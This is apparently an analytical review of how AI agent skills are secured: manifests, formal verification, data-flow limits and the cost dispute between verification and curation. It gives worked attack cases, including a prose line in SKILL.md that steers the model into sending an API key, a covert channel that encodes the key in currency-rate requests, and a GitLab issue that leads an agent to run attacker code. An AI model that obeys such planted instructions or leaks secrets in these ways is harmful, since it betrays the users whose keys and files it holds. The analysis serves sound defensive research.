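The first condition is a machine-readable manifest that names the folder, the file and the host. Broad categories are not enough because they can't separate honest skills from malicious ones. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 ClawHub skills for eight broad capabilities and ten dangerous combinations of them, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They found that 869 of the skills (57%) individually matched at least one combination. The honest expense-report skill would also match, as would a skill that sends the user's SSH keys to a stranger.

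Patterns can also be too loose. If a manifest allows every address under a hosting company's domain, an attacker may be able to rent one of those addresses. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* tolerates manifests that declare more than a skill uses, because an operator can compare the declaration with the log afterwards, but by then the attacker already has any key the skill stole.

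Next, a monitor has to check every effect, including those of the commands that Claude Code runs while it loads SKILL.md. Metere claims that any program that adopts the SKILL.md format can intercept every tool call, but a monitor that waited for the model's tool calls would miss those commands.

The third condition is that the analysis covers all the code, or assumes the worst about any code it leaves out. Otherwise the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs, as happens when SkillFortify misses a host name in a settings file. An operating-system sandbox meets this condition without analysing the script.

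A hard guarantee would have to limit data flow as well as actions. Without limits on data flow, the prose variant gets through, and restricting the format of requests would only delay it. Suppose the rates host accepts only a date and a currency code, and the instructions in SKILL.md have the model request rates for dates and currencies that encode the API key. With 10,000 dates and 150 currencies, there are 1.5 million possible requests, so each can carry about 20 bits. A 40-character key (about 238 bits) would leak in 12 ordinary-looking requests.

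The property therefore restricts where the data comes from. To enforce it, a small trusted program could copy the three permitted fields from each receipt and pass them to a script that has network access but can't open the receipts. A second script, without network access, would write the report. The model would supply no arguments to the networked script. The user could no longer use a project code as the reference on a request.

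Finally, someone has to repeat the check after each change to the skill, its manifest or the runtime, and after installing a second skill. Otherwise the guarantee applies only to the older files, and an update like the one to the Paperclip skills would go unchecked. A change to a linked web page needs no new check, because the guarantee already allows for anything the attacker might write there. Switching to another model doesn't need one either.

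### Two obedient skills that leak a key

Suppose the user installs key-check, a benign skill that reads the `.env` file and warns when an API key is about to expire. Its manifest declares access to that file but not to the network. The user also has the prose variant of expense-report installed. The runtime checks each skill's actions against that skill's manifest but does not restrict data flow.

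1. The agent runs key-check, which reads the key and prints it with its expiry date. The manifest allows this.
2. The key is now in the conversation, along with the instructions of both skills.
3. The agent follows the extra sentence in expense-report and passes the key to the script as a reference.
4. The script sends the reference to the rates host. The manifest allows this too.

The first skill never used the network, and the second never opened the `.env` file. Reading secrets and contacting an outside host are dangerous together, so let F be the set of those two capabilities, and let D₁ and D₂ be the sets of capabilities that the two manifests declare. Neither D₁ nor D₂ contains all of F, but D₁ ∪ D₂ does.

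Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. In his model, some capabilities can be reached only by combining several others, so two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) also states that if a combination is safe, its parts must be safe, but that the reverse doesn't always hold.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He adds an efficient way to compute everything a set of capabilities can reach, and has a provisional patent on it. Someone still has to write down the rules for combining capabilities, and a missing rule would hide a leak. Of 900 records of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained steps that needed more than one capability. Combinations are therefore routine, but this figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

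Bhardwaj makes two statements about combined skills that seem to conflict. He claims that if two skills are each confined to their declared capabilities, the combination is confined too. He also lists combined skills as future work, because their security properties may differ from the union of the individual ones. Both statements can be true. Write U₁ and U₂ for the levels of access that the two skills use, D₁ and D₂ for the levels they declare, and ⊔ for taking the higher level for each resource. Then:

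if U₁ ⊑ D₁ and U₂ ⊑ D₂, then U₁ ⊔ U₂ ⊑ D₁ ⊔ D₂

This is correct, but the combined declaration D₁ ⊔ D₂ permits both reading the key and using the network, so the two skills together can leak the key while staying within it. SkillFortify's installation check can't prevent this, because it compares each skill separately with the capabilities that the user allows. Metere's dispatcher doesn't stop the leak either, because the skills pass only data between them, not permissions.

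### How often combinations are dangerous

Wang and colleagues looked for dangerous pairs of skills on ClawHub. On their own, 651 of their 1,520 skills matched none of the ten dangerous combinations of capabilities. Of the 211,575 pairs these 651 skills form, 47,075 (22%) matched at least one combination when the scanner pooled the two skills' capabilities. One example pairs an expense reader with a productivity tool that has network access.

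Most of these matches were false alarms. Wang and colleagues estimated that 18% were real risks (95% interval 11% to 27%), based on a reviewer's examination of 200 matches, weighted by how common each combination was. If that rate also applies to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who had seen two language models' verdicts before deciding.

They also tested whether a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more likely to misbehave. Six models received a direct request to download and run a program. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair, so the pair didn't cause the compliance. An agent with an unrestricted shell can already read files and use the network without any skill. Composition matters most where a runtime actually limits each skill, because combining skills then undoes those limits.

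*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its tool, KnotScryer, links one skill's output to another's input only if the data types are compatible, the agent can read the output and supply the input, and the skills' files contain evidence for this. It then searches for routes that carry private or untrusted data to a forbidden action.

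In one case, the first skill inspects projects on the code-hosting service GitLab and the second installs and runs software. An attacker writes a public issue that names a project to install. The agent reads the issue with the first skill and runs the attacker's code with the second. The attacker doesn't have to publish or alter a skill.

Among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review, KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains. Attacks through them succeeded 79% of the time on average, across nine combinations of agent software and model. The tool follows only a limited number of links from each output, so 612 is not an estimate of how many chains exist. A scanner of single skills rated every member safe in only 13.7% of the chains, although Li and colleagues claim that such scanners can't detect them. A warning about one member wouldn't reveal the chain, but it might have kept that skill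 from being installed.

An installer could pool the capabilities of all installed skills and warn about dangerous combinations, as Wang and colleagues propose, but it would produce many warnings. Someone with ten skills chosen at random from the 651 has 45 pairs of skills and could expect about ten warnings, of which perhaps two would be real.

Labels on the data are more precise because they stay with the key no matter which skill read it. The runtime could also give each skill a separate session and ask the user before passing data between sessions. Without one of these measures, the guarantee for expense-report can't cover sessions that include other skills.

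### The specification gap

Even if all five conditions hold and expense-report is alone in its session, the script could still convert every amount at an inflated rate and write a false claim in the user's name, which might lose the user their job. This would not violate the guarantee, because the script would open only the receipts, change only the report and contact only the rates host.

A proof can show that the specification permitted an action, but not that the user wanted it. Some gaps are easy to close. For example, the specification could require the total to equal the sum of the amounts, each multiplied by the rate the provider returned. It would also need a trusted source of rates, since the attacker may run the provider. It is much harder to specify whether a particular dinner was a business expense.

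What the user wants also changes from one request to the next. In the GitLab case, the second skill's purpose is to run a project, so a reasonable manifest permits it, but the user had asked the agent only to inspect one. A permission that lasts as long as the skill is installed can't adjust to each request.

Metere divides the work similarly, with people deciding whether a skill should exist and machines checking whether it stays within its declared capabilities. He argues that an insider who publishes a malicious skill with an honest manifest leaves excellent evidence, because the signed manifest lists exactly what the attack needed. That should help investigators, but it helps the victim only if somebody reads the manifest beforehand and recognises the danger. The prose variant's manifest is identical to the honest one, so reading it would not reveal the attack.

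### The trusted base and three precedents

For expense-report, the trusted base includes the program that checks tool calls, the sandbox, the operating system's kernel, the small program that copies fields from receipts, and the hardware. If the user relies on script analysis instead of a sandbox, the trusted base also includes the analyser. An error in any of these can make the guarantee false even if the proof is valid.

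Engineers can verify parts of the base. According to Metere, Amazon's policy language Cedar has a formally verified evaluator, the component that decides whether a rule permits a request. His own runtime, enclawed, has no such proof yet, but he describes writing one as straightforward but laborious.

Three older projects give an idea of the labour involved. Xavier Leroy described the CompCert compiler in 2009, and Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the seL4 operating-system kernel the same year. The table shows both as they stood then, along with Astrée, the analyser used on Airbus flight software.

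| System | What the proof or analysis establishes | What it assumes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The compiled program behaves as its C source prescribes | The assembler, linker and proof checker work | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 | The kernel's C code does only what its specification allows | The compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code work | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C |
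| Astrée | A program has no run-time errors of certain kinds, such as division by zero | Inputs stay within stated ranges, and the compiler works | Automatic for each program, after its developers had tailored it to flight-control software |

CompCert also has a specification gap, since it faithfully compiles any mistakes in the source. It has also had errors in parts that its proof didn't cover. Researchers at the University of Utah found these in 2011, when they tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code.

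At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying a 200-line expense script would take one person more than five months. A simple script would probably take far less time, because kernel code is unusually difficult to verify and language models may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. Even so, few skill authors would pay for a proof of each new version.

The precedents suggest focusing the effort on software that many skills share. Astrée's developers built one analyser that can check many programs, and a verified kernel can restrict programs that nobody has verified. A proof about the sandbox that confines expense-report would also apply to every other skill the sandbox runs.

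### The dispute over cost

Metere argues that strict declarations make agents more useful. Without them, a cautious company has to approve every step or forbid anything risky, which makes the agent not worth having. With a proof that the skill stays within its manifest, the runtime can allow permitted actions without human approval. He adds that a marketplace can review 100 skills by hand but not 100,000, and that each update makes the previous review outdated. He also predicts savings on audits and insurance, but his company develops the runtime, and he gives no figures from companies that have adopted his scheme.

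The argument for layered detection and curation is that some skills can't be specified tightly. A research skill has to follow links to hosts that its author couldn't have listed, and a software release skill may need to run any build command. An accurate manifest for either would permit almost everything, so proving that the skill stays within it would guarantee very little, and a narrower manifest would break the skill. Enforcement can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks, as it did in the CaMeL banking tests. On this view, a marketplace would do better to catch common attacks, remove bad skills quickly and have people review the most popular skills.

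Metere concedes part of this, as he expects most skills to stop at the "tested" level and recommends formal verification for the few that can make payments, change the structure of a database or start other programs. But Method A would reject many of the skills that can start other programs.

The disagreement depends largely on how many useful skills could work under a narrow manifest, which nobody appears to have measured. The 651 skills that matched none of Wang and colleagues' dangerous combinations suggest that the number is substantial. This is weak evidence, because their scanner's capability labels agreed only slightly with a language model's on a sample of 50 skills.

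A skill can also be open-ended in one respect and strictly limited in another. The research skill could contact any host if it ran in a session with no credentials or private files, since it would have nothing secret to send. The user couldn't ask it to consult private notes, but that seems a reasonable trade-off. Strict limits would be even less inconvenient for expense-report, which uses only one folder and one host.

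A guarantee is hardest to provide for skills that need both private data and the open internet, such as an assistant that reads someone's email and follows the links in it. Labels can protect some of that data, but the assistant sometimes has to send private information to people its author couldn't have named in advance. For those messages, the user still depends on detection, curation and a person who reads each one before it is sent.
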